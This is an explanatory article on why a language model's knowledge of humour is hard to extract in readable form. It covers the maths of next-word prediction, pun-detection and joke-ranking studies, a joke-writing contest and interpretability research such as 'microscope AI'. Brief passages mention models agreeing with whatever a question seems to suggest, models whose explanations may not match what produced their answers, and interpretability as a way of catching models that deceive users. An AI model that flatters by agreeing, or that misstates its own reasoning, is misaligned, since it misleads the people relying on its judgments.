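# Why it is hard to extract a language model's knowledge of humour in a form people can understand

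## Jokes, weights and readable knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which can finish puns, rank cartoon captions and explain many jokes. Whatever the models have learned about humour is stored in billions of numbers, and nobody, including their developers, has yet turned those numbers into an account of what is funny that a person could read and use. This is a problem in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

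One small joke is enough to show the difficulty:

> The tailor won his court case because he had an excellent ___

The plain ending is "lawyer" and the pun is "suit", which can mean something a tailor makes or a case brought to court. The joke is one of the 205 fill-in-the-blank puns used in Neural Mechanics' *Do LLMs Know What a Pun Is?*, a demonstration project from a Northeastern University course on the inner workings of neural networks. The project tested the joke on five of Meta's Llama models, which range from 3 billion to 405 billion weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network). All five finished it with "lawyer". According to *Creating the Puns 205 Dataset*, the project's notes on method, each model had 21 tries at each joke, 20 with some randomness and one that took the most likely word, so none of the 105 tries at this joke produced the pun.

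These models may still contain something that could produce "suit". When Neural Mechanics placed two finished puns before jokes of this type, the larger models switched to pun endings far more often. Newer models may well finish the tailor's sentence differently, but the problem does not depend on which ending a model produces.

### From eleven words to "lawyer"

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Llama 3.1's list has about 128,000 entries, and a token covers roughly four characters of English on average, according to Meta's technical paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Common words like "suit" and "lawyer" are usually single tokens, so the unfinished joke is about eleven tokens long.

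Each token then becomes a vector, which is just a list of numbers. In the largest model the list is 16,384 numbers long. At this stage the vector for "case" is the same whether the case is in a courtroom or on a luggage rack. The layers change that. The largest model has 126 of them, one after another, and each does two things. An operation known as attention lets every position take in information from earlier positions, which is how the vector at "excellent" can come to carry something about tailors and courts. A second operation, the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), reworks each vector on its own. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a set of notes for the same course, puts the first layer in simplified form:

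$$x_1 = x_0 + \text{attention}_1(x_0) + \text{MLP}_1(x_0)$$

The plus signs matter here: a layer adds to what is already in the vector and does not start afresh.

After the last layer, the program predicts the next word from the vector in the final position, the one for "excellent". Call it $x$. For every token $w$ in the vocabulary the weights include another list of 16,384 numbers, $u_w$. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives the token a score, $u_w \cdot x$. (Northeastern University's *Week 4* describes each $u_w$ as a direction that "votes" for its token.) A function known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

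$$p(w)=\frac{e^{u_w\cdot x}}{\sum_v e^{u_v\cdot x}}$$

The sum at the bottom runs over the whole vocabulary. Divide the probability of one ending by the probability of the other and that sum cancels:

$$\frac{p(\text{lawyer})}{p(\text{suit})}=e^{(u_{\text{lawyer}}-u_{\text{suit}})\cdot x}$$

Anyone who has the weights can calculate this ratio as precisely as they like. The higher score for "lawyer" completely explains, in one sense, why the model favours that word, but it leaves open why $x$ came out of 126 layers pointing more towards "lawyer" than towards "suit".

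(Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so "suit" was always possible. If its average probability over the five models had been much above 3 in 100, the 100 random tries would probably have turned it up at least once.)

A language model's weights are numbers that are fixed once training ends, and they are the same whether the model processes a joke, a recipe or a tax form. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing one input, and they are different for every sentence. There are a lot of both. Processing the eleven tokens of an unfinished joke through 126 layers produces nearly 23 million activations, counting only the vectors that come out of each layer.

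### Where the weights come from

Training sets the weights. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers don't know how to choose good values in advance, so they start with random ones and give the model the simple task of predicting the next word in a snippet of real text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely.

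Suppose the training text contains the tailor joke with its proper ending. Training then nudges the weights so that "suit" becomes slightly more probable after those eleven words. This also shifts many other predictions, because they all use the same weights. A news story about a man with an excellent lawyer nudges the probability of "suit" back down. The largest Llama 3.1 model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens this way, and what it has learned about jokes is the combined effect of all those nudges, most of which came from text unrelated to jokes.

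People do make choices about how a model is trained. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a training mix of roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Humour has no share of its own, and the developers cut back on arts and entertainment, which they considered over-represented on the web. After the main training, they tuned the model with human feedback over several rounds, using sample answers and comparisons between better and worse ones. A rater who picks the funnier of two replies shapes the model's humour, but only by judging examples. Nobody has to write down a rule for what makes a joke work, and quite possibly nobody involved could.

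This is normal in the field, for humour and for nearly everything else. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies of the company's own Claude models "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". This had not changed much a year later. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly, says it is "often difficult to predict, even for developers" how and why models acquire new capabilities.

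### Encoded and readable knowledge

Encoded knowledge is whatever in a model's weights lets it perform a task, whether or not anyone can state it. Readable knowledge is a statement, rule or diagram that a person can understand, check and apply without running the model.

A model may encode knowledge that does not appear in a given output, so a list of what it has said is a poor guide to what it has encoded. The larger Llama models answered "lawyer" every time, but on jokes like this one a couple of neighbouring puns were often enough to produce the other kind of ending. Northeastern University's *Week 0* describes a starker case from work on the Chinese DeepSeek models, whose internal representations contained information about politically sensitive topics that the models refused to express.

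A readable rule for the tailor joke might be *end on a word with two meanings, one from the courtroom and one from the tailor's trade.* Anybody can understand and apply this rule, and it does yield "suit". But it also yields "brief", since briefs are both legal documents and garments, and it doesn't indicate which word is funnier, so it is incomplete as a rule about humour. The rule also came from a person looking at the joke, not from examining the network, so it could be an excellent rule about puns and still be a false description of what happens inside Llama. An accurate description of the network might likewise be a bad guide to comedy, for instance if the network relies on some quirk of how people lay out jokes on web pages.

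Encoded knowledge can sometimes be turned into readable knowledge. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. Where a person would add and carry, the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards. Their description is fully readable, because a patient person could use it to do the sums on paper. But modular addition has one right answer to every question and an exact mathematical theory that people knew long before the network existed, and it is not obvious that jokes have either.

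### Reading, inspecting and reusing

Extracting what a model knows about humour can mean any of three things, and achieving one does not guarantee the others.

Some people want the model's knowledge of humour written as a statement they can read. It would be like the two-meanings rule, but it would describe the model accurately and be good enough to tell joke endings that work from those that don't.

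Others want to inspect the network to find out which part does what. For the tailor sentence, a researcher could run the model twice, once on the sentence alone and once with other puns before it, then copy some of the activations from the second run into the first to see whether "suit" becomes more likely than "lawyer". If copying one small group of activations had this effect and copying other groups did not, the researcher would have learned where something pun-related happens, but might still be unable to say what the rule is. Sharkey and colleagues break this kind of work into three steps: divide the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Their practical standard for understanding a network's decisions is being able to use that knowledge to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such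 as controlling it. For the tailor sentence, that might mean predicting how the model will end it when the tailor becomes a baker or a surgeon, before anyone runs the model.

Some people want to reuse the model's knowledge of humour without running the model. A comedy writer might want this, or a psychologist trying to improve a theory. David Bau, in Northeastern University's *Prologue* to the course (January 2026), hopes for AI discoveries in "forms that human minds can grasp and build upon".

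People can easily get all the weights of some large language models. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) announced that the weights of all the Llama 3.1 models were available to download. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, offers the largest one to people who accept the licence and give their contact details. The download consists of many files, most of them between 3 and 5 gigabytes. The model has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

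The token "suit" is easy to find in the model, and so is its list $u_{\text{suit}}$, one of about 128,000 such lists. The list consists of 16,384 unlabelled numbers, so nothing marks one number as the garment and another as the lawsuit. The model also has no separate file for puns. Printing out all the lists would not bring anyone closer to a sentence about why the joke works.

The weights at least make inspection possible. A researcher who has them can run the tailor sentence, record every activation and change any of them, which is more access than a neuroscientist gets to a brain. Outsiders cannot do this if the developer keeps the weights private. Even with this access, Quanta Magazine writes, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation". The network's parts are not labelled. Individual neurons, which look like the natural units, tend to respond to several unrelated things. Quanta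 Magazine also reports cases in which researchers switched off one component and others took over its function, which makes it hard to tell what the first had been doing.

The logit lens gives a partial view of how a model reaches its answer. It applies the final scoring step to the vectors of earlier layers, as though the network had stopped there. In the example in Northeastern University's *Week 1*, the model is completing "Miles Davis plays the", and the readings go "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and finally "trumpet". The same method would show at which layer "lawyer" starts to score higher than "suit", but not why. *Week 1* cautions students that observations like these are not yet explanations.

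The only way to use whatever Llama has encoded about jokes is to run the model. Meta concedes that a model of this size is challenging for the average developer. Even after the company rounded the weights to 8 bits for large-scale use, the model needed a whole server node. The licence allows developers to train other models on Llama's output, and some of what Llama has encoded about jokes could pass into a smaller network that way, but nobody could read that network either.

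### Six claims

Six claims would together explain why it is so hard to extract a model's knowledge of humour in a readable form, and each is open to dispute. (1) Models know something about humour beyond the jokes they have stored. If this is false, there is little to extract except a list of jokes, and some researchers suspect that it is false: Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, in *What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?*, found that most models struggled to generalise to carefully crafted new puns, and Jose Camacho-Collados, quoted in Cardiff University's *Why the long interface*, calls their understanding of puns "just an illusion". (2) Existing theories of humour do not state what the models have learned, though a defender of one could answer that the models have merely rediscovered it. (3) With present tools, researchers can find traces of the knowledge inside networks,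 and ways to influence it, but no rule. An optimist will reply that the tools are new. (4) Models do not reliably describe the knowledge in their own words. Northeastern University asks its students, as an open question, whether models can ever articulate the concepts they use. (5) The knowledge may have no short statement. This is difficult to establish, since failing to find a short rule does not show that none exists. (6) A true statement might still be of no use to people, because it could be too long to hold in mind or depend on distinctions they cannot draw, although people can sometimes learn new distinctions.

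## What language models can do with jokes

The first of the six claims is that models have some knowledge of humour beyond the jokes they have stored. We can test this through at least four abilities. Given the tailor sentence, a model might *recognise* that it is a joke when it ends in "suit" but not when it ends in "lawyer". It might *rank* "suit" above "brief" as an ending. It might *explain* that a suit is both a garment and a court case. Or it might *write* the line without having seen it before.

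Doing well on one of these tasks does not show that a model can do the others, because they call for different abilities. A program can recognise many jokes from their layout, because people write jokes in a fairly small number of shapes. Layout helps much less with ranking, since all the candidates are jokes. A fluent writer can produce an explanation for a sentence that contains no joke. Writing a joke involves searching for one, and plenty of people who would laugh at "suit" would never have thought of it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, survey research on memes, cartoons and comics and sort it into recognition, interpretation and generation. They warn that a model that gets better at labelling jokes will not necessarily get better at explaining or writing them, since it can reach the right label through recurring surface patterns.

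### Recognising puns

The simplest test of recognition gives a model a sentence and asks whether it contains a pun. Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, ran this test on seven models from 2024 and early 2025. On PunEval, a cleaned-up version of a much-used collection from 2017, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 93.0%. F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of sentences labelled as puns that really are puns) with recall $R$ (the share of real puns that the model finds):

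$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The researchers then assembled 128 puns that they had found on websites, remembered or made up, and rewrote each one to remove the pun. GPT-4o's best score on this set was 86.9%, and the other six models' best scores ranged from 75.0% (Mistral 3) to 83.6% (Llama 3.3). These scores are less impressive than they look because half the sentences are puns, so a program that always answered "yes" would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 67%.

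The researchers trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019, to detect puns using part of the PunEval collection. It scored 92.5% on the rest of the collection, about as well as GPT-4o, but 64.0% on the new puns, which is worse than answering "yes" every time. When they plotted RoBERTa's internal representations of the PunEval sentences, they found clusters that often matched stock templates, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". RoBERTa apparently got its high score by learning patterns in the collection, without learning much about puns in general.

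The larger models have a milder form of the same problem. In PunEval's test portion, 173 sentences follow one of six stock patterns, and 171 of them are puns, so a model can label nearly all of them correctly just by recognising the pattern. Zangari and Marcuzzo built a set of 1,200 sentences that all follow these patterns, half of them puns and half not. One of the puns is "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke", and the matching non-pun ends in "chaotic" instead. Precision, the share of sentences labelled as puns that really were puns, fell by 15 to 21 percentage points in all seven models. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, found 98.3% of the puns, but its precision was only 69.5%.

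Their harshest test keeps almost the whole sentence and destroys only the double meaning. The researchers took 200 puns and replaced the word that does the work, four times over. "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" works because "dragon" also sounds like "drag on". The replacements were:

- "wyvern", which means nearly the same as "dragon"
- "prolong", which means nearly the same as "drag on"
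- "brag gone", which sounds similar but makes no sense here
- "tick", a random word

A model should reject all four. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the type of prompt that worked best for each model. The ordinary test set contains both puns and non-puns. The last two columns give the average over the four kinds of replacement and the difference, in percentage points, between that average and the ordinary score.

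| Model | Ordinary test set | Similar-sounding replacement | Random replacement | All four kinds | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 46.5 | 40.3 |
| Mistral 3 (24B) | 79.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 | 41.0 | 38.3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 85.3 | 23.3 | 49.2 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 85.8 | 19.2 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 10.5 | 41.8 | 28.3 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama (70B) | 86.1 | 9.7 | 34.3 | 27.9 | 58.2 |
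| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.2 | 11.8 | 21.5 | 19.2 | 68.0 |

Every model did worse on the ruined puns taken together than random guessing, which would score 50. The models go wrong when a sentence looks like a pun but isn't one. They don't answer "yes" to everything, because on 100 randomly generated sentences without puns, the same models with the same prompts were right between 83% and 99% of the time.

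Some of this is a little unfair to the models. "Brag gone" still sounds quite a lot like "drag on", so a generous reader might call the result a pun, though a terrible one. Zangari and Marcuzzo concede that language experts have not fully checked their new sentences and that a few may contain accidental puns. But it is hard to justify calling "Long fairy tales have a tendency to tick" a pun, and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted nearly four in five sentences of that kind. The researchers suspect that models tend to agree with whatever a question seems to suggest, and that splitting text into tokens hides how words sound. Neither explanation is established, and the results do not show how models from 2026 would perform.

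### Explaining them

In the same study, some prompts required the model to go beyond a yes or no and name the word that carries the pun and the second word it evokes. In a pun on "suit", the two are the same word. Some versions also required the meaning of each. The researchers awarded up to two points for naming the two words correctly. GPT-4o averaged about 1.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1 came next, and Mistral 3 was well behind.

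Having to name the words also made the models better at recognition. It raised precision by 9.8% on the sentences with stock patterns. So an explanation can improve recognition, at least if the model has to produce one along with its answer.

Language models can also explain a pun where there is none. Five native English speakers reviewed 80 wrong answers on the altered puns from each of three models. In 66 of GPT-4o's 80, the model proposed a meaning that the rest of the sentence did not support. In 50, it paired two words that were not similar enough in sound or spelling to make a pun. In one example, GPT-4o still explained the sentence as a pun after "ukulele" had replaced "attention".

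DeepSeek-R1 is the clearest case of the two abilities coming apart. When it correctly said that a sentence was a pun, it was one of the two best models at naming the right words, by a wide margin. It also accepted more than 70% of the altered puns. Its good explanations of real puns would have given no hint of this. (Whether a model's explanation describes what actually produced its answer is a different problem again, and a harder one.)

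### Ranking jokes by how funny they are

The best-known tests of ranking use *The New Yorker*'s regular contest in which readers write captions for a cartoon. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) turned the contest into three tasks: matching a caption to its cartoon, picking the funnier caption, and explaining the joke. Models fell well short of people at judging which captions were funny, according to the summary in *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, Zhang and colleagues collected 250 million public ratings of captions and found that models' rankings still differed systematically from people's.

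A year later, Zhou, Chen and colleagues claimed that the gap could be closed. Their paper, *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), is subtitled "small-scale human alignment enables expert-level humor ranking", where alignment means adjusting a model to people's preferences.

This claim matters for extraction because, if a small amount of data about people's preferences really is enough, the model probably already had most of the knowledge it needed. A modest number of comparisons could hardly teach it wordplay, cartoon conventions and office manners from scratch. But the model may instead have learned some simple habit of the voters, such as a taste for short captions, and we can't tell from an accuracy score which explanation is right.

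Fettach and colleagues tested models on a different game, *Cards Against Humanity*, in which players complete a sentence on a black card with one of the mostly rude phrases on their white cards. In the makers' online version, one player sees a black card and ten white cards and picks the funniest white card. The researchers sampled 4,947 of these rounds and gave them to five models between January and March 2026. Each model saw every round twice, with the white cards in a different random order each time.

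Picking at random would match the player's choice 10% of the time. The models matched it between 13% and 18% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, followed by Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored lowest. A very crude rule, which ignores the black card and picks whichever white card has won most often in other rounds, did better than any of them, at 19.1%. A conventional machine-learning program trained on players' choices got 19.8%.

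The crude rule, however, had the advantage of drawing on 84,110 rounds of other people's choices in the same game, while the models had seen none of those rounds. Each round records only one player's choice, so nobody knows how often a second player would have agreed. If a second player would agree around 20% of the time, the models are not far from the best anyone could do, but if the figure is 50%, they are doing badly. Fettach and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot show how often players would agree. The instructions also required the models to reply with just the number and text of a card, so the test measured their snap judgement.

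Pairs of models picked the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds, far more often than they matched the player. They shared some topic preferences. Every model except GPT-5.2 picked cards about the body 31% to 40% of the time, compared with 21% for people. All five models picked cards about politics and society 6% to 8% of the time, compared with 14% for people. The models also favoured certain positions in the list, even though the order was random and therefore unrelated to how funny a card was. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the third card far too often, Grok 4 favoured the tenth, and Claude Opus 4.5 leaned towards the early ones.

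To see how much of the models' behaviour these habits explain, the researchers fitted a simple formula to each model's choices. It has the same softmax form that turns scores into word probabilities in a language model:

$$p(k)=\frac{e^{\beta\cdot x_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10}e^{\beta\cdot x_j}}$$

Here $x_k$ records only the topics of white card $k$ and its place in the list, and $\beta$ holds the weight that a particular model appears to give to each topic and place. The formula uses the possible punchlines but not the setup, which is on the black card. It still predicted Grok 4's pick in 36.1% of new rounds. Grok 4 chose the same card on both showings of a round only 63.3% of the time, so that is roughly the most that any such formula could achieve. For GPT-5.2, the formula predicted 17.1% of picks, and the model chose the same card on both showings 49.5% of the time.

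A good part of Grok 4's apparent sense of humour in this game is a tendency to pick certain topics and options at the end of the list. GPT-5.2's choices are much less predictable from topic and position, but they don't match people's choices any better. It is unclear what else influences them.

How one asks also makes a large difference. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, compared two ways of predicting which of two jokes people had preferred. Simply asking a language model which joke was better gave the right answer 41% of the time for jokes from Reddit, 32% for a set rated by paid assessors and 37% for one-liners by language models. All three are below the 50% that guessing would give, which is peculiar. Doing the opposite of what the judge said would have been a better strategy. (Tikhonov and Ivanov don't explain it. One possibility is that the judge often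 failed to name a winner and they counted this as a mistake.)

Instead, they had a language model describe how the jokes in each pair differed, and reduced thousands of these descriptions to 17 aspects of humour, among them wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline. The language model then compared the jokes on each aspect, and a small statistical model, fitted to people's choices, combined the results into a prediction. The predictions were right 83%, 64% and 77% of the time. But the version fitted to Reddit votes was barely better than guessing on the other two sets, which had different audiences.

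Anyone can read the list of 17 named aspects and their weights, but it shows only which judgements matter to an audience. A language model still has to make those judgements, such as which of two jokes has the clearer punchline, and the list doesn't explain how it does so. The weights also come from people's votes, so they don't necessarily describe how the model would rank jokes on its own.

### Writing new ones

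In January 2026, SemEval, a long-running series of contests in language processing, held its first contest in writing jokes. Its announcement, *MWAHAHA* (2025), short for Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate, required every joke in the main part to contain two words that rarely occur together or to relate to a given news headline. The organisers chose these constraints to make it difficult to retrieve an existing joke from the web. Online volunteers then picked the funnier of two jokes written to the same brief.

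The organisers turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual scale, the difference between two ratings gives the chance that A beats B:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Thirty-seven teams entered the contest described in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026), many with elaborate systems. For comparison, the organisers entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, and it tied for first place in every part of the contest.

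*RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example of the entries that competed with the plain system, Gemini 2.5 Flash. RAGthoven used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to plan a joke using two academic theories of humour and a few examples from a collection of 98 jokes, write twelve versions, criticise them and choose the best. In English it scored 1045 and the plain system scored 1081, so by the formula the plain system would win about 55 times out of 100. RAGthoven had the higher rating in Spanish (1182 to 1140) and a slightly lower one in Chinese (1045 to 1053). The margins of error overlap in all three languages, so the official result is a tie in each.

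Tikhonov and Ivanov also entered. They believe that choosing between candidate jokes is now harder than writing them, so they had Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 produce 50 jokes for each brief and used their 17 aspects to pick one. They scored 1041 in English, in the same nine-way tie for first, and came second in Spanish.

Nine systems may have finished within 47 points of one another because whatever makes these jokes work is already in the model and clever instructions add little. That would be encouraging for anyone hoping to extract it. But the volunteers' choices may also have been too noisy to reveal moderate improvements, which could produce similarly close scores. The contest included no jokes by people, so it can't show whether any of the entries were funny by ordinary standards. Tikhonov and Ivanov cite blind tests from 2024, by Tikhonov and another colleague, in which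 carefully prompted models produced jokes about as good as human ones. They also point out that such comparisons usually put the models at a disadvantage, because published human jokes have already been through a selection process.

In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had nine models write jokes for SemEval's headlines and for 400 prompts of other kinds, and used language models as judges. On the headlines, GPT-5 won 84.0% of its contests, ahead of Kimi K2 (67.8%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (62.6%). HumorGen-7B, a small model, came fourth, but readers may want to discount this result slightly because Ajayi and Mitra trained the model themselves. Llama 3.3 70B won only 21.8%, and Qwen 2.5 7B came last with 6.5%.

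The main judge was Llama 3.3 70B, which also competed and came second from last. Ajayi and Mitra also asked three people to judge 90 pairs of jokes, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was between 0.33 and 0.45 for pairs of people, and between 0.43 and 0.46 for Llama paired with each person. So although Llama was poor at writing jokes, it agreed with people on these jokes about as well as they agreed with each other.

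Ninety pairs is a small sample, and the researchers picked their judges after discarding others that had not worked properly. They also had the judge go through each joke's mechanism and delivery as part of its decision. This may be why it did so much better than Tikhonov and Ivanov's judge, which was given only the question.

Together, the studies give an unusually complete picture of Llama 3.3 70B. It can usually tell a pun from an ordinary sentence, but it still labels most puns as puns after someone has edited them so that they no longer work. It is among the better models at naming the words that make a pun work. When asked a structured question, it compares jokes roughly as people do, but the jokes it writes are poor. A single score for "understanding humour" would not show these differences.

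### How much of this is memory?

The suspicion that models only repeat jokes comes from a 2023 experiment in which Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for jokes. More than 90% of the 1,008 jokes they got were the same 25, according to Tikhonov and Ivanov.

Newer models can clearly do more than that, at least when they have to, since no collection of 25 jokes will cover 300 headlines. But repetition has not gone away. Tikhonov and Ivanov still thought it necessary to draw on three models, sample their less likely outputs and remove near-duplicates. When GPT-5 lost a contest in Ajayi and Mitra's tournament, the judge's most common complaint was cliché. Every joke at SemEval had to fit a brief, so the SemEval contest cannot show whether a 2026 model would keep repeating a few jokes if someone just asked it for one.

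"Memory" here could mean that a model stores whole jokes, or that it stores joke templates and fills in the gaps. These two possibilities need different evidence. Storing templates would explain why "Old … never die" causes so many false alarms.

Stored shapes can't fully explain how models judge jokes, even for puns. In Zangari and Marcuzzo's last test, GPT-4o accepted 92.8% of the 200 intact puns, and 42.5% of the same sentences with a random word in place of the pun. Only that word changed, so a model that relied on shape alone would have accepted both versions equally often. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the smallest gap of the seven models, at 18.5 points. All seven accepted a sentence more often when the replacement sounded like the pun word, or meant nearly the same, than when it was random. The models appear to respond to the sound and meaning that puns depend on, without reliably checking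 that two readings fit the sentence.

Memorisation could explain some of this. Zangari and Marcuzzo say that many of these puns may well have been in the models' training data, and a model that had memorised the fairy-tale joke might accept "wyvern" simply because the altered joke is close to the original. Most models also had trouble with Cocchieri and colleagues' new puns, which again suggests memorisation. So the sceptics have a fairly strong case on puns, at least against the models of 2024 and early 2025.

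Memorisation is a much weaker explanation for the results with jokes about headlines. Llama 3.3 agreed with three people about which of two jokes was funnier about as well as they agreed with each other. It could not have remembered the answers, because other models had only just written the jokes. Writing a joke for a new headline also takes more than recalling an old joke, although it might take only a memorised structure and a good sense of which words to put in it.

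The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the first claim, that models have learned something about humour beyond a list of jokes. This evidence is stronger for comparing jokes than for recognising puns. But anyone who extracts this knowledge will have to separate it from other influences on a model's choices. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 strongly prefers whichever card came third when it picks the funniest, and a faithful account of how it chooses would have to include that preference.

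## Why researchers study puns, and what one experiment found

A full account of how a language model handles humour would have to cover puns, captions, clichés and a tendency to pick the third card in a list. Nobody is close to writing one, so some researchers start with a single concept that they can test on a few hundred sentences. The project behind the tailor joke starts with puns. David Bau, who teaches the Northeastern course, built it as a worked example for his students, but he also has broader reasons for wanting to extract knowledge from networks.

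### From AI to people

In December 2025 Bau asked an AI coding agent to improve a web page that draws the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. He had written the page by hand in 780 lines. The agent's version had more than 18,500 lines, and it drew fractals faster and deeper than anything he could have written. He says in Northeastern University's *Prologue* that he understands perhaps a tenth of the new code. When the agent offers him two ways of doing something, he can't tell which will be easier to maintain or which contains a subtle bug. He expects much the same to happen in medicine, law and finance.

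*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues that interpretability could help by moving knowledge from AI systems to people. Bau ranks this above two other purposes for the field: catching models that deceive their users, and finding out what intelligence is, now that there is a second kind to study. He says researchers don't do enough to transfer knowledge. To show that it is possible, he points to Lisa Schut's work, which used the chess program AlphaZero to teach people new ideas.

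Humour is an unusual case for Bau's argument, which is mostly about discoveries that no person has made. There is little sign that models know more than people about being funny. But funny people generally can't explain how they do it. If a model has learned some of the same skill, researchers can at least examine and change its internal parts, which they can't readily do with a person. People would gain from this a description of something they already do.

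### Microscopes

The idea of learning from a model by inspecting its internals is several years older. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, which Evan Hubinger posted as evhub (2019), describes a proposal called "microscope AI". Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, imagined that people would train a network to predict a large body of data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and act on those insights themselves, while the network took no actions. His example was Google Translate. People normally use its translations, but microscope AI would give them access to everything about language that the system had learned in order to translate. Applied to humour, it would give people access to whatever the network uses to produce jokes, rather than the jokes themselves.

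Olah was optimistic that, with enough work, researchers could translate a network into code that people understand, although the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. He was less optimistic that microscopes would replace other kinds of AI, because he expected systems that act on their own to be more competitive. He ranked microscopes last of the four benefits he saw in interpretability.

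Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, was not convinced and suggested the board game Go as a test. By then, Go programs stronger than the champion-beating AlphaGo had been freely available for some time and had changed how people thought about the game. Players had learned from the programs' moves and the winning chances they calculated. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go by looking inside the programs, though he wasn't sure how hard anyone had tried. Most of what researchers know about models and jokes also comes from the models' answers.

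Filan made another point that applies to humour. Even if a network uses concepts that people would find easy, those concepts may be hard to recover from its parts. Human brains contain many concepts that humans understand, yet neuroscientists still struggle to identify them from the brain's wiring.

### One concept at a time

Northeastern University's *Week 0* proposes an "atlas of neural concepts", a map of the internal structures that drive models' behaviour. A concept here is a structure that keeps the same function when the wording, or even the language, changes.

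The course's model for such a discovery is a 2019 experiment by Bau and colleagues on a network that generates pictures of bedrooms. They generated one picture with a lamp and marked the pixels that the lamp lit up. Then they regenerated the picture about 9,000 times, each time with a different neuron switched off, and ranked the neurons by how much the marked pixels changed. One neuron turned lights on and off in many other bedrooms, although nobody had labelled the lighting in the training pictures.

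A discovery like this counts as inspection. Finding the pun equivalent of the lamp neuron would not by itself give anyone a readable rule. The course leaves open what an atlas entry should contain.

To fill the atlas, the course puts doctoral students from other fields into teams with machine-learning students and members of Bau's lab. The reasoning is that interpretability researchers have good instincts about AI safety but weak ones about which concepts matter in law or medicine. The course suggests topics such as politeness, burden of proof and musical harmony.

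The teams judge whether their ideas are feasible, interesting, novel, ethical and relevant. Feasibility rules out many of them. Bau (2026) pointed out in a lecture on 3 February that nobody can study joke awareness in a model that doesn't understand jokes, and that OpenAI won't let outsiders look inside ChatGPT. The pun project needed a model that was both good enough at humour and open to inspection, so it started by testing five Llama models.

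### Why puns?

Bau told his students that he picked puns mostly because they are funny. Neural Mechanics also gives some more serious reasons.

A pun uses two meanings of one word at once. "Draft", for instance, can mean an early version of a manuscript or the annual selection of players by American basketball teams. The project compares this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The comparison is loose, since the two meanings of "draft" belong to English and don't depend on neural networks. But a pun does require a model to handle both meanings at once, at a known place in the sentence.

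Puns may also reveal something about humour in general. The project suggests that the moment of seeing both readings might produce the feeling that something is funny. Another open question is whether the mechanism a model uses for puns also has a role outside jokes. Researchers could test this by suppressing the mechanism and checking whether the model gets worse at interpreting ordinary ambiguous words. If it did, the mechanism would be much more interesting than one used only for puns.

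Puns are also practical to study because they are easy to count. Each joke in the project has a list of plain endings and a list of punning ones, so a computer can mark thousands of answers without anyone judging how funny they are.

Puns are convenient to study, but a pun ending isn't necessarily funny. One of the rejected candidates was about a farmer who got up early because he had to make "hay". It is a pun, but the model that rated it gave it about 3 out of 10. Even a perfect account of how Llama finds puns might not explain why "suit" is a better ending than "brief", and it would probably reveal very little about irony or slapstick.

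### Is this a good use of anyone's time?

Bau wrote *In Defense of Curiosity* in response to a blog post on "pragmatic interpretability" by Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Bau says Nanda once hoped to understand neural networks completely and now accepts that partial understanding is still very valuable. Bau expects this pragmatic turn to bring more work on detecting deception by AI.

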